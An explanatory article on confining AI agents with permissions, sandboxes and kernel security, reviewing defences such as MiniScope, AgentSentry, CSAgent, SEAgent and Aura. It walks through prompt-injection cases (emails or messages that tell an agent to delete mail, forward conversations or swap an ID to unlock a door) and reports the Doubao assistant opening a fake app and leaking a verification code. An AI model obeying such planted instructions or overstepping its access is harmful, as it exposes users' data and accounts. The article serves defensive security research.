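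The paper illustrates this with an email attack. A user asks an agent to reply to a message about an event, and the message contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. But deleting requires a broader scope than the agent has, so MiniScope asks the user to approve full access to the mailbox. The user can see that a reply shouldn't need full access and refuse.

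MiniScope computes the minimum permissions for the agent's plan, which may differ from what the user's request needs. If an injection changes the plan, those permissions cover the attacker's step too, and only the user can block it, by refusing permission when prompted. If the user has already granted a scope that covers the step, no prompt appears. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude such attacks from their guarantee.

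*AgentBound* applies another part of Android's design, the manifest, to tool servers, programs that offer functions to agents. A tool server declares in advance the access it needs, as an app does.

### How MiniScope compares with asking a model

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on the methods and scopes of ten real services, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom. Each service had between 32 and 247 methods. A language model wrote the user requests because data from real users was scarce and raised privacy concerns.

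The main comparison was with language models that chose the scopes themselves. Each model received the plan, a list showing which scopes allowed which methods, and an instruction to apply least privilege. The proprietary models, GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found the optimal scopes in 70 to 83% of cases. The open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, did so in 20 to 34%.

The proprietary models' usual mistake was to choose too much access for the task, and they rarely chose too little. For tasks involving several apps, GPT 5's scopes allowed 12% more methods on average than MiniScope's, and Qwen3's allowed more than twice as many. The models did well on services such as Dropbox, where each method belongs to one scope, but worse on Google Calendar and Google Drive, where scopes overlap and are nested.

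In these percentages, "optimal" means matching MiniScope's own answer, so a model that chose a read-only scope with more methods would have been counted as wrong. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones might do much better. The case for a solver holds even if the gap is small, because once the scopes and the quantity to minimize are fixed, a solver always finds the minimum, and text in an email can't change its answer.

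MiniScope also added only 1 to 6% to the time an agent took, not counting the time users spent answering prompts. For tasks across several apps, an agent took about 5 seconds with MiniScope and 20.5 seconds when GPT 5 chose the scopes. Having GPT 5 choose them added about 50,000 tokens, or roughly six cents, to each such request. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18 and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

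Zhu and colleagues then used the solver to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their listed actions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that allowed 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. It only offered to read emails, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete them. Claude's Google Drive connector had a similar problem with an optional scope. In these cases the companies could have reduced the agent's access without removing any advertised features.

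### Coding and desktop agents

An agent on a computer is harder to confine by listing what it may do, because it often works through a command shell. A single shell command can start other programs that read files, change them or connect to the internet. A user who approves the command may not know what those programs will do.

Coding agents therefore often combine permission prompts with a sandbox. Google's *Manage agent permissions* describes both for the agent in Android Studio, Google's program for writing Android apps. The agent must ask before it first does certain things, such as changing project files, reading credentials, running shell commands or contacting tool servers. The user can allow the action once or always. A sandbox also limits the shell's network access and file writes unless the user explicitly allows them.

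Suppose the user lets the agent run a project's tests, and one of the test scripts tries to upload the source code to an unknown server. The permission prompt doesn't prevent this, because the user did want to run the tests, but the sandbox can still block the upload. If the agent tries to read a file that contains a password, the prompt has to protect it, because Google describes the sandbox as limiting writing and network access, not reading.

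Android Studio groups some permissions to avoid asking the user too often. Permission to write files also covers the related tools, and an agent that already has permission to read can run common commands for listing files or searching text without a prompt. According to Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs low-risk actions automatically and asks the user about high-risk ones, such as using the network.

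Desktop agents that operate other programs through the screen raise the question of whether permission to control a computer should be separate from permission to access its data. Cross (2026), in *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control*, reported that Apple had separated the two in a November beta of macOS 27.3, replacing a single permission called "Device Control and Data Access" with "Accessibility" and "System & App Protection Override". Cross wrote that users could now limit an agent to particular apps or folders, and that macOS would show when one app was controlling another.

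Three days later, Google released a version of Gemini that can operate Mac apps. Cross reports that users choose which apps it may access, can watch it work in a live preview, and get a prompt before sensitive operations. Choosing "Always allow" for an app carries the permission over to later tasks.

Separating control from data access makes sense for a program that needs only one of them. A tool that rearranges windows doesn't need the user's documents, and a backup program doesn't need to press buttons. The two are harder to separate for an agent that works through the screen, because it has to see an app to operate it. Cross says Gemini can read login codes that appear in a messaging app on the Mac without opening the files where the app stores its messages.

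## The case that an agent is not an app

Critics of the comparison with apps point out that Android's sandbox keeps each app away from other apps' data, whereas an agent's job is largely to carry information and actions between apps. For example, an agent might read a login code in one app and type it into another. According to *ActReal* (2026), a paper on detecting automated phone use, an agent built into the system needs to be able to do four things for such tasks: read the screen, launch apps, get information from several of them and act in them. These abilities also let it cross most of the boundaries that the sandbox sets up.

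A related problem is that permissions are granted for a resource, such as the user's email, rather than for a task. This works tolerably well for an app that does one job. But an agent that gets access to email on Monday to find a verification code still has it on Tuesday, when it could forward emails from the bank. In *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a mismatch between mobile permissions, which belong to an app and stay in force whatever the user currently wants, and an agent's tasks, which keep changing and involve several apps.

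### The confused deputy

The security problem behind this objection is older than smartphones. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its home folder, so the company let it write to any file in that folder. The folder also held the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

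Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Blocking its access to the billing file would not have protected the folder's other sensitive files, or any added later. Blocking it from writing debugging output anywhere in the folder would have stopped users who might have had a legitimate reason to put it there. The company added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

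Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a thing and authorizes whoever holds it to use that thing. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

The confused deputy problem existed on Android before AI agents did. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of an app that lacks the location permission but gets the location through the system's settings app.

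An agent has much broader authority than the compiler had. Suppose a user asks it to check the messaging app for where a friend, Ana, wants to meet, and then to book a trip there in a ride app. A stranger has also sent the user a message containing an instruction to forward the user's recent conversations. If the agent obeys, it uses the user's authority for the stranger's purpose. Android's checks don't prevent this, because the request comes from an agent the user has allowed to operate the messaging app.

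The compiler's code at least kept its two purposes apart, but a language model can't be relied on to do that. So giving an agent capabilities helps only if something other than the model decides which ones the task needs.

### The Doubao phone

These concerns became practical in December 2025, when ByteDance and ZTE released the Nubia M153 in China, a phone with the Doubao assistant built into its operating system. According to *Turing Test on Screen* (2026), Doubao interprets the screen with a vision model and simulates taps using the INJECT_EVENTS permission. A user could ask it to open WeChat and tell their wife when they would be home.

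*Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined the assistant's permissions and tested it from the outside. The component that operates apps could also read the screen's contents directly and rearrange or close running tasks. The paper calls this set of permissions "God Mode". In one test, the assistant opened a fake WeChat app because it recognized apps by their names and icons, without checking who had signed them. In another, the user asked it to forward a recent message, and it sent a verification code to another contact. However, Doubao refused to delete emails or transfer money, and it couldn't take screenshots of screens that apps had marked as secure.

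Apps have the opposite problem, since they can't reliably distinguish an agent's taps from a person's. Zou and colleagues point out that an app must either weaken its defences against malware that taps the screen or block agents too. Many of China's biggest apps blocked agents. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that WeChat, Taobao and Alipay did so within days, and that banks could not tell the agent's actions from the user's. Defenders of the phone attributed the blocking to commercial rivalry, because an agent that does the shopping takes traffic away from the shopping app. Security and rivalry are both plausible motives, and the apps may have had both.

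ByteDance then restricted what Doubao could do in finance, rewards and gaming, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). Excluding whole kinds of apps reduces the risk, but Zou and colleagues object that it also makes the assistant less useful. They want controls fine enough to limit what an agent does inside an app.

### Whittaker's objection

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, makes the objection from an app developer's perspective. Its messaging app, Signal, uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a conversation can read the messages. Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025) quotes her as saying that an agent's access to Signal messages "is an attack vector" and "really nullifies our reason for being."

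In a talk posted on Dailymotion, Whittaker describes an agent that arranges an evening out. It needs the user's calendar, credit card, browser and Signal account, and it combines their data in a context window, the text the model works from. She calls the result "a data slurry" and says that it breaks "the blood-brain barrier" between the app and the operating system. An attacker who hijacks the context window doesn't need to break Signal's encryption. The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* reports that she repeated the warning at Davos in January 2026, and that she wrote in The Economist that companies building agents into their operating systems were "hollowing out" the privacy Signal can promise.

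Whittaker also says that the context window has "effectively root permissions". She contrasts this with Signal, which is an ordinary app. Computer Weekly quotes her as saying that Signal has no root access and can't read the user's calendar. Her claim about root permissions is too strong for Android if taken literally, but Signal's users are still exposed, because an agent can read their messages off the screen without opening Signal's files.

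Android's own rule of multi-party consent also supports the objection, because Computer Control doesn't require the target app's developer to consent. Even if users may show their own messages to anyone they like, their conversations include other people, and Sacks reports that people in China raised the same issue about bystanders whose data was in shared chats.

### How much a list of apps helps

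Supporters of Android's approach can reply that Doubao is a poor example, because Computer Control makes an assistant name its target apps for each session. For the ride to meet Ana, the agent would get access to only the messaging app and the ride app. A planted message couldn't make the agent open the banking app, and the agent couldn't open Signal unless the user had approved it as a target. This is a good answer to Whittaker's picture of an agent with access to the calendar, card, browser and messages all at once.

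Restricting an agent to a list of apps protects much less when an app on the list both receives text from strangers and can send information out, as messaging and email apps do. Cai and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to register for a new app and get the verification code from an email. The agent can't finish unless the email app is on the list. But the email with the code also contains an instruction to forward private mail, which the agent can follow without leaving the email app.

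A list of apps also doesn't control the direction information moves between them. Ana's address should go from the messaging app to the ride app, but the same list would let the agent copy the user's past trips from the ride app into a message. Most tasks need only one or two operations in each app, and several research groups have tried to limit agents to those operations.

### Permissions that last for one task

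AgentSentry, the system that Cai and colleagues propose, ties permissions to the user's task. One component turns the user's command into a structured description of the task. Another uses this description and a set of prepared security templates to produce temporary rules of the form

$$(\text{Agent}, \text{Resource}, \text{Operation}, \text{Context}) \rightarrow \{\text{Allow}, \text{Deny}\}$$

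The resource can be as narrow as emails from a single sender, and the context specifies the rule's task and duration. AgentSentry intercepts every action the agent attempts and blocks it unless a rule allows it. The permissions expire when the task ends.

For the registration task, the rules let the agent read emails from the new app's domain for a short time. No rule allows sending email, so AgentSentry blocks the forwarding, but the agent can still read the code and complete the registration. Cai and colleagues demonstrated this on an Android emulator, where the agent forwarded the mail when it ran without AgentSentry. They tested only this scenario and report no success rates, so their test shows that the defense can work but not how often.

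Such rules help less when the task itself requires the dangerous operation. Ji and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, an earlier defence that decides the sequence of operations from the user's request alone. In their test, a homeowner asked an agent to let their daughter into the house, using an ID from a recent message. Text planted in the message replaced the ID, and the agent carried out the planned steps but let in the wrong person. Similarly, a rule that allows the agent to book a ride doesn't ensure the car goes to the right place.

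### Rules written before the agent runs

In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) object to having a language model write rules while an agent is running. When they had a model write a policy for the same function several times, on a setting meant to minimize randomness, the policies had an average similarity of only about 0.76. Two users could therefore get different protection for the same task, and developers would have no fixed set of rules to correct.

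Their system, CSAgent, moves this work to the app's development. Developers write the rules themselves or have a language model draft them for review, and a service in the operating system enforces them. The rules for a function depend on what the user is trying to do and on current conditions. For deleting a file, Gong and colleagues give these examples:

| The user's purpose | Conditions for deleting the file |
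|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | It is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
| Remove a particular file | The user's request mentions it, and the system doesn't depend on it |
| Organize many files | It is a verified duplicate or out of date, and a recent backup exists |

While the agent runs, a language model matches the user's request to one of the purposes the developers anticipated. The model bases its choice on the request and trusted system data, so text planted in a message shouldn't affect it. If the conditions aren't met, CSAgent can ask the user or give the agent a hint about what to do instead.

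Agents that tap the screen are harder to control in this way, because a tap is only a pair of coordinates. CSAgent's tools analyze the app's source code in advance to determine what each button does. When the agent taps, CSAgent identifies the button at that point and looks up its rules. This could give much finer control than a list of apps, but someone with access to the source code has to prepare the rules for every app.

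Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. CSAgent reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.0%. It also reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed under attack, from 53.8% to 35.5% overall and from 64.8% to 18.1% in the tests with the workplace chat service Slack. Many of the tasks relied on web pages or emails, which Gong and colleagues had classed as untrusted. They also ended a task as soon as CSAgent refused an action, whereas a real system could ask the user and continue.

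The paper's main figure, that CSAgent blocks over 99.36% of attacks, is an average that includes results from two other benchmarks. For these two, Gong and colleagues paired user requests with actions that didn't match them and checked whether CSAgent rejected the actions. This is a fair test of the rules, but it didn't involve a live attack on an agent. CSAgent increased agents' running time by less than 5% on these two benchmarks, but by 48% on AgentDojo.

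### Following the information

Another approach is to base the decision on where information has come from. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which draws a graph of each exchange as it happens. The user, the agents, their tools and any databases are points in the graph, and an arrow shows that information has passed from one to another. Before an agent uses a tool, SEAgent compares the path that led there with a set of rules. One rule blocks an agent from using a tool if

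- unfiltered information from an outside source has reached the agent, and
- the tool changes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

SEAgent can block the action based on the path alone, so it doesn't need to detect whether the outside text contains an attack or whether the model has been misled by one. It starts a new graph for each user request, but if the agent retrieves something from an earlier exchange, SEAgent restores that item's arrows.

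This also works when one agent misleads another. In a case study, Ji and colleagues installed a web search agent from an untrusted source, and that agent asked a trusted smart lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent was authorized to open it and would have done so, but SEAgent blocked the request because the path to the lock began with an untrusted agent.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, where 7% to 80% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, depending on the kind of attack. The only evidence on agents misleading each other comes from the case studies, because no large benchmark for this existed.

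Ji and colleagues modeled SEAgent's rules on SELinux, and every tool and agent carries labels that the model can't change. SELinux refuses anything its policy doesn't list, so a missing rule breaks a feature. SEAgent instead allows any action that no rule matches, so a missing rule can let an attack through.

Strict rules about outside information can also block what the user wants. If Ana's message counts as unfiltered outside information, the rule above would stop the agent from booking the ride. Ji and colleagues found only two false alarms in their tests of ordinary tasks, both after an agent had consulted Wikipedia, but they measured false alarms on a different benchmark from the attacks. The drop in completed tasks that Gong and colleagues found suggests that false alarms would be more common in tasks that depend on messages, emails and web pages.

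*AOHP* tracks information too, but mainly to keep secrets from the agent. This modified version of Android replaces private data with placeholders before the agent receives it. If the user wants a ride home, the agent might put a placeholder for the home address in the destination field. A trusted component looks up the real address in a protected store, checks the policy, asks the user if necessary and fills in the field. AOHP also marks private data, and the mark stays with the data when the agent copies or combines it, which is called taint tracking. The system checks these marks before data is displayed, stored or sent.

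The evidence for AOHP's security is thin. Its developers built a payment app, labeled the sensitive fields and ran five checks, all of which AOHP passed. Other apps may not have these labels, in which case AOHP has to guess which data is private. The developers also report that an agent completed 75.6% of 30 tasks on AOHP, compared with 54.4% on ordinary Android, but that measures how well the new interfaces work, not their security. Placeholders suit card numbers and addresses, which an agent can use without knowing them, better than Signal messages, because an agent can't summarize a conversation it isn't allowed to read.

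### Dividing the agent into parts

After studying Doubao, Zou and colleagues concluded that no single agent should have access to everything. In Aura, the design they propose, a system agent interprets the user's request and makes a plan but can't operate other companies' apps. Each app has its own agent, which runs in a sandbox and receives only the information it needs for its part of the task. All communication between agents goes through a protected module called the Agent Kernel, which is separate from the Linux kernel.

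For the ride to meet Ana, Aura would work roughly as follows:

1. The system agent plans the task and asks the messaging app's agent where Ana wants to meet. The Agent Kernel confirms the identity of both agents. It also checks that the permissions needed for the step, $P_{req}$, fall within the maximum set for that agent, $S_{max}$, which a central registry has approved and signed.
2. The messaging agent returns the address. The Agent Kernel marks it as tainted because it came from outside.
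3. The system agent passes the address to the ride app's agent, which tries to make the booking. Payments are on a list of critical operations, so the Agent Kernel stops and shows the user what is about to happen.
4. If the user approves, the Agent Kernel removes the mark and the booking goes through.

The stranger's instruction to forward conversations would also trigger these checks, because it would send data off the phone. A message that changed the destination would reach step 3, where the user would have to notice the wrong address.

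Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from a benchmark called MobileSafetyBench:

| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed (of 35) | 26 | 27 | 33 |
| Harmful instructions carried out (of 45) | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Average time per ordinary task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |

These results favour Aura, but the two systems were tested under different conditions. Doubao is a commercial product that operates real apps through the screen. Aura ran on a simulated phone with a different language model, and its app agents called mock functions that returned clean text. Some of the difference, especially in speed, may therefore come from the model or the easier interface.

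The results also provide little evidence about confused deputies, because only ten of the 45 harmful tasks involved prompt injection and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. Their failures were in tasks that called for judgment about offensive, unethical or private content. One of these tasks did involve carrying information between apps. The user asked for a memo to be forwarded, and Doubao included a passcode despite an instruction in the memo not to share it. Aura stopped the message because a language model in the Agent Kernel compared it with the memo's instructions. That model also caused one of Aura's two failures on ordinary tasks by rejecting a harmless action.

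Aura also records where each piece of information in an agent's memory came from, so a stranger's text would still count as untrusted if the agent recalled it weeks later. *AgentKernel* (2026), a later version of the design, connects the agent to the protected module through only three interfaces, for the language model, tools and storage. Developers can therefore audit or replace the module without changing the agent.

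Aura needs app developers to cooperate, because someone has to build an agent for each app. Zou and colleagues expect companies to build these agents once they compete to carry out users' requests instead of competing for users' attention. Companies with large apps blocked Doubao, which shows that they will resist an agent that takes over their apps' screens, but they may accept one that uses only the functions they choose to offer. Sacks reports that Alipay, which blocked Doubao, has launched its own portal through which agents can order food and use financial services.

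## The case that no permission scheme survives a compromised kernel

AgentSentry's temporary rules and Android's lists of target apps are data that ordinary software applies. The phone's kernel stops other programs from rewriting that data or software. An intruder who takes over the kernel can therefore change or ignore the limits, however well designed they are.

Researchers who build defences for agents usually assume that the kernel hasn't been compromised. *Agent-Warden* (2026) presents a monitor that tracks which files an agent's processes use. The paper treats the agent's software as untrusted, but assumes that the Linux kernel is sound at the start and that the agent hasn't gained kernel-level privileges. *AC4A* (2026) presents an access control system that treats both the agent and its language model as untrusted, but trusts the framework that enforces the permissions. These assumptions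 are reasonable, since no defence can address everything, but the results hold only while the kernel is intact.

Google acknowledges that the sandbox depends on the kernel, writing that an attacker who wants to leave the sandbox generally "must compromise the security of the Linux kernel". Mayrhofer and colleagues add that a phone with a compromised kernel no longer meets Android's compatibility requirements and loses many of its security and privacy assurances.

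### What each check relies on

The photo app with UID 10123 had to pass several checks to get the user's contacts, and two more would have kept it out of the banking app's folder. Each check relies on a stored value or an input that something else has to protect:

| Check | What it relies on | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The user's tap on "Allow" | The kernel, which controls the touchscreen and passes on the tap |
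| System-call filter | The list of permitted calls for the app's process | The kernel, in its own memory |
| SELinux, for calling the contacts provider | The labels of both processes, and the policy | The kernel, in its own memory |
| Identity of the caller | The UID in the record of the app's process | The kernel, in its own memory |
| Contacts permission | The grant for UID 10123 | A system service, which the kernel keeps other processes out of |
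| App-op | A switch set to "allowed" | A system service, which the kernel keeps other processes out of |
| Ownership of the bank's folder | The owner's UID (10145) and the mode (700) | The kernel, which controls access to storage |
| SELinux categories on the bank's folder | The categories of the process and the folder | The kernel, which holds one set in memory and controls access to the other |

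An intruder in the kernel can change any of these values, or the code that compares them. Storing the permission grants outside the kernel doesn't protect them from such an intruder. The service that keeps them is an ordinary process, and only the kernel prevents the photo app from altering its records, by separating the two processes and protecting the file. An attacker who took over that service could change the grants without compromising the kernel.

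An intruder who controls the kernel may not need to change the permission system at all. The checks run when a process makes a request, and kernel code can read a file without making one. The intruder could copy the contacts database without any app holding the contacts permission, and the user would see no prompt.

Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't solve this. When a developer is careless, one check can catch what another misses, but an intruder in the kernel can defeat them all at once.

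Smalley and Craig wrote that SELinux "cannot in general mitigate kernel vulnerabilities". It also can't stop anything its policy allows, or protect against other components with direct access to memory or storage, such as a compromised baseband processor, the chip that handles the mobile connection. In one of their tests, though, a malicious app obtained root's UID and the kernel still denied it root's powers, because its process kept an ordinary app's SELinux label.

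### What the intruder gains on an agent's phone

Kernel control exposes app data whether or not the phone has an agent. An intruder can read apps' private folders, as well as messages in memory once an app has decrypted them. An agent adds several things worth stealing or changing.

An intruder who compromises the kernel can reach the context an AI agent has gathered. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) says a personal assistant may rely on a knowledge graph that links the user's emails, messages, calendar events and activity across apps. Without the graph, an intruder would have to find these in separate apps and work out how they fit together. Google evidently considers the risk serious, because in October it announced a vault for such data that is meant to stay secure even if the whole operating system is compromised.

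An intruder in the kernel may also be able to steal the agent's credentials, such as the tokens that let it use a cloud model or the user's email account. If the agent's software holds a token in ordinary memory, the intruder can read it and use it from another computer. Cleaning the phone wouldn't end that access, so someone would have to revoke the token as well.

The claim that no permission scheme survives a compromised kernel is too broad, because narrow permissions still limit what an intruder can do with a stolen token. The email service enforces the token's scopes on its own servers, which the phone's kernel doesn't control. A token that only allows reading calendar events can't be used to delete them. But if a system like MiniScope ran on the phone, the intruder could take the real credentials it protects, with every scope the user had granted so far.

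An intruder in the kernel can also change the agent's consent records, which include the user's decisions about which apps the agent may operate and the list of apps whose functions it may call. The intruder doesn't need these records to act, but falsifying them could let the agent keep its access after the user had withdrawn it, or make an action look as if the user had approved it.

The activity history has the same weakness. AppFunctions records which agent called which app, and Mehta and AssembleDebug expected Android's new agents page to cover third-party agents as well as those made with Google's Spark. An intruder could read these records to learn the user's habits, delete entries that reveal an attack, or add false ones. A copy on a server would preserve what the phone had reported before the attack, but anything the phone reported afterwards could be false.

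*AOHP*'s defences against a hijacked agent are also vulnerable to a compromised kernel. Placeholders hide the user's home address from the agent, but *AOHP* puts its protections and task records in the mobile operating system. An intruder who controls the kernel could read the address from the store of real values, unless something below the kernel protects that store.

### Keys in separate hardware

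Some protections don't depend on the kernel alone. Most Android phones can keep cryptographic keys in a trusted execution environment, a mode of the main processor that the hardware isolates from the kernel. Some also have a secure element, a separate chip with its own processor and storage. An app sends data to this hardware, which encrypts or signs it and returns the result without revealing the key.

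Willden (2017), in *Keystore Key Attestation*, gives the example of a banking app. The customer signs in once with a password, and the bank registers a public key whose private half stays in the phone's secure hardware. At later logins, the phone proves its identity by signing a challenge from the bank. An attacker who has compromised the kernel can't copy the private key to another phone.

Android Developers' *Android Keystore system* warns that an attacker who compromises the operating system might be able to use any app's keys on the device, though not extract them. This is partly because Android relies on the caller's UID to keep one app's keys from another. According to the Android Open Source Project, the keystore, the service through which apps use these keys, includes that UID when it looks up a key. The kernel supplies the UID, so the UID is no longer reliable once the kernel is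 compromised.

A developer can reduce this risk by requiring the user to authenticate before the hardware uses a key. The secure hardware checks the PIN itself, so a compromised kernel can't fake a successful check. But some keys stay usable for a set time after the user authenticates, and an intruder could use them during that time. Other keys require authentication for every operation, which protects payments better but prevents an agent from using them unattended.

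Even then, a compromised kernel could show the user one payment and submit another for signing. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe Protected Confirmation, an Android 9 feature that addresses this. The secure hardware takes control of the screen, shows a message and waits for the user to press a physical button. A server can then verify that the user confirmed that exact message. An intruder with full control of the kernel can't produce the confirmation without the user's cooperation, so the feature would be a good way to approve an agent's purchases.

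These features protect only the apps that use them. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2026) analyzed 490,119 Android apps and found that 56% of those that reported collecting sensitive data used no trusted hardware. Only 5% referred to the secure element in their code. Developers may use the hardware even less than these figures suggest, because an app counts as using it if it does so once, and 94.7% of the places where apps set up such keys were in third-party components.

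The secure element is also slow. Blessing and colleagues found that the one in a Pixel 8 took about three seconds to encrypt one mebibyte, roughly the size of a small photo. That is fast enough to protect another key, but too slow to process an agent's whole collection of messages and screenshots. Even if it were faster, the agent would still have to work with decrypted data, and an intruder could read that data without the key unless the work also happened somewhere protected.

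Encryption helps protect the user's files from a compromised kernel if the phone has restarted and the user hasn't yet entered the PIN. The phone derives the keys for those files from the PIN and a hardware-protected secret that the kernel can't read. Mayrhofer and colleagues say that a kernel compromise could bypass the lock screen only after the first login following a restart. Phones spend most of their time past that first login, and background agents do most of their work then.

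### Verified boot and remote attestation

Verified boot prevents an intruder from permanently replacing the kernel. The phone has a public key in storage that software can't alter. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, a phone with a locked bootloader starts only if the maker has signed the operating system with the matching private key. Each boot stage checks the next before handing over control, and a counter in protected storage prevents an attacker from installing an older signed version with known flaws.

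A restart therefore removes an intruder whose code exists only in the running kernel, but the kernel still has the same flaw unless the owner has installed a fix. Verified boot checks the system software but not the user's data, so a forged permission grant or a malicious app can survive the restart. A factory reset deletes these along with the rest of the user's data.

Attestation lets a server check a phone's condition remotely. The phone's secure hardware signs a certificate that describes one of its keys and states whether the bootloader is locked and whether the phone passed verified boot. Willden points out that it makes little sense for an app on the phone to check the certificate, because a compromised operating system can interfere with that check. The server has to do it. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* advises developers to confirm that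 every signature in the certificate chain is valid, that the chain leads to Google's root key, and that no key in it has been revoked.

The main weakness of this kind of attestation is that it describes how the phone started. If an attacker exploits a kernel flaw an hour later, the certificate can still correctly show a locked phone with verified software. This matters for agents because some designs use a phone to approve what an agent does elsewhere. *I-HITL* (2026) proposes such a scheme for human approval, which relies on attestation to show that the approving app is genuine and that nobody has rooted the phone. A kernel attack that left no trace in the attestation could undermine this scheme.

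### Owners who root their own phones

Owners can root some phones without an attack by unlocking the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and installing modified software. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader*, the owner has to turn on a developer option, restart the phone into a special mode, give the unlock command and accept a warning. The phone then erases the user's data and clears its memory, so a thief can't read the data by unlocking the bootloader.

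Unlocking the bootloader is also visible in the boot state. According to the Android Open Source Project's *boot flow*, the bootloader reports "green" for a locked phone with the maker's key, "yellow" for a locked phone with a key the owner has chosen, and "orange" for an unlocked phone. e Foundation's *What is the bootloader?* lists the drawbacks for people who install its Android-based system, /e/OS. While the phone is unlocked, it doesn't enforce verified boot, malware can survive a restart, and some apps won't run. The foundation adds that an unlocked bootloader isn't a remote vulnerability by itself.

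An intruder who exploits a kernel flaw in a running phone skips all these steps. The phone erases nothing, shows no warning and can still report "green". A bank that relies on attestation may therefore reject a phone that a careful owner has unlocked and accept one that an intruder controls. The bank has some reason to reject the unlocked phone, since it can't easily tell what the owner has changed, but "green" is weak evidence that the kernel is sound.

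A device can be rooted without an attacker controlling its kernel, and the kernel can still enforce limits on every app to which the owner hasn't given root. But some rooting tools also exempt chosen processes from SELinux, and an owner who does this for an agent removes most of its confinement. An attacker could then use prompt injection to misuse powers that no ordinary app has, without exploiting a flaw.

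### Making the kernel harder to reach

Supporters of Android's design reply that SELinux and the system-call filter, though they fail once the kernel is compromised, make a compromise less likely because they stop apps from reaching some of the kernel's code.

Mayrhofer and colleagues report that, besides limiting ioctl, Android 6 removed apps' access to a debugging interface that accounted for 9% of the kernel vulnerabilities apps could reach, and Android 7 restricted a performance-monitoring call that accounted for 11%. Google has also made the remaining flaws harder to exploit, for example by having the kernel check that its own code makes only expected function calls.

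But the ioctl limits block only some commands, and apps need some access to the kernel to work. Every app must be able to open the Binder driver, for instance. Smalley and Craig found cases where SELinux made a kernel flaw unreachable or harmless, but they wrote that this wasn't true of "all or even most" such flaws.

Mayrhofer and colleagues also report that hardening the software above the kernel has made the kernel a more attractive target. Most of Android's kernel vulnerabilities have been in hardware drivers from chip makers. Linux runs these drivers inside the kernel and can't sandbox them there, so a flaw in one driver can endanger the whole system.

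The reply is therefore a good argument for keeping the layers, since they make a compromise less likely. The structural argument, however, is about what happens after a compromise. Even if the layers stop nine attacks in ten, the tenth still exposes the agent's context and credentials.

The structural argument is limited because it applies to anything that enforces rules, not just the kernel. Researchers have also found design flaws in trusted execution environments, and an attacker who compromises one can defeat the protections that depend on it. Moving protection out of the kernel helps only if the new enforcer is harder to compromise. Mayrhofer and colleagues argue that separate security chips are harder to compromise because they offer attackers far fewer ways in than the main processor does.

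## Who answers permission prompts, and how well

An intact kernel enforces whatever permissions are on record, including ones nobody should have granted. Permission prompts therefore limit an agent only if whoever answers them refuses access the task doesn't need. Researchers have tested prompts answered by the user, by the agent itself, and by a program that predicts what the user would say.

### How people answer Android's prompts

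The early evidence was discouraging. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the permission lists that Android used to show at installation. They surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. To avoid making the second group think about security, they told them only that the study was about how people choose and use apps.

In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The share was about the same in the observed group, where four of 24 people looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped. Fatigue may explain this, since about 90% of apps showed such a list.

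Few people understood the permissions either. Only 8 of 302 respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers contained at least one correct choice. Still, a fifth of the observed group could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions.

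For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones for a week to learn which permission requests they would refuse if they could. The phones logged each time an app used something that a permission protects. In one case, Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks while the user was playing Solitaire. The phones also took occasional screenshots, which participants later looked at to say which requests they would have blocked. At least 80% would have blocked something, and participants wanted to block more than a third of the requests. Their answers depended mainly on whether the type of data worried them and whether they understood why the app needed it.

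Those were opinions given afterwards, with time to think. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia et al., 2021) recorded about 36,000 real decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, who used their own phones for 30 days. Most of the decisions were answers to the runtime prompts that replaced the old list. Participants refused 16.7% of requests.

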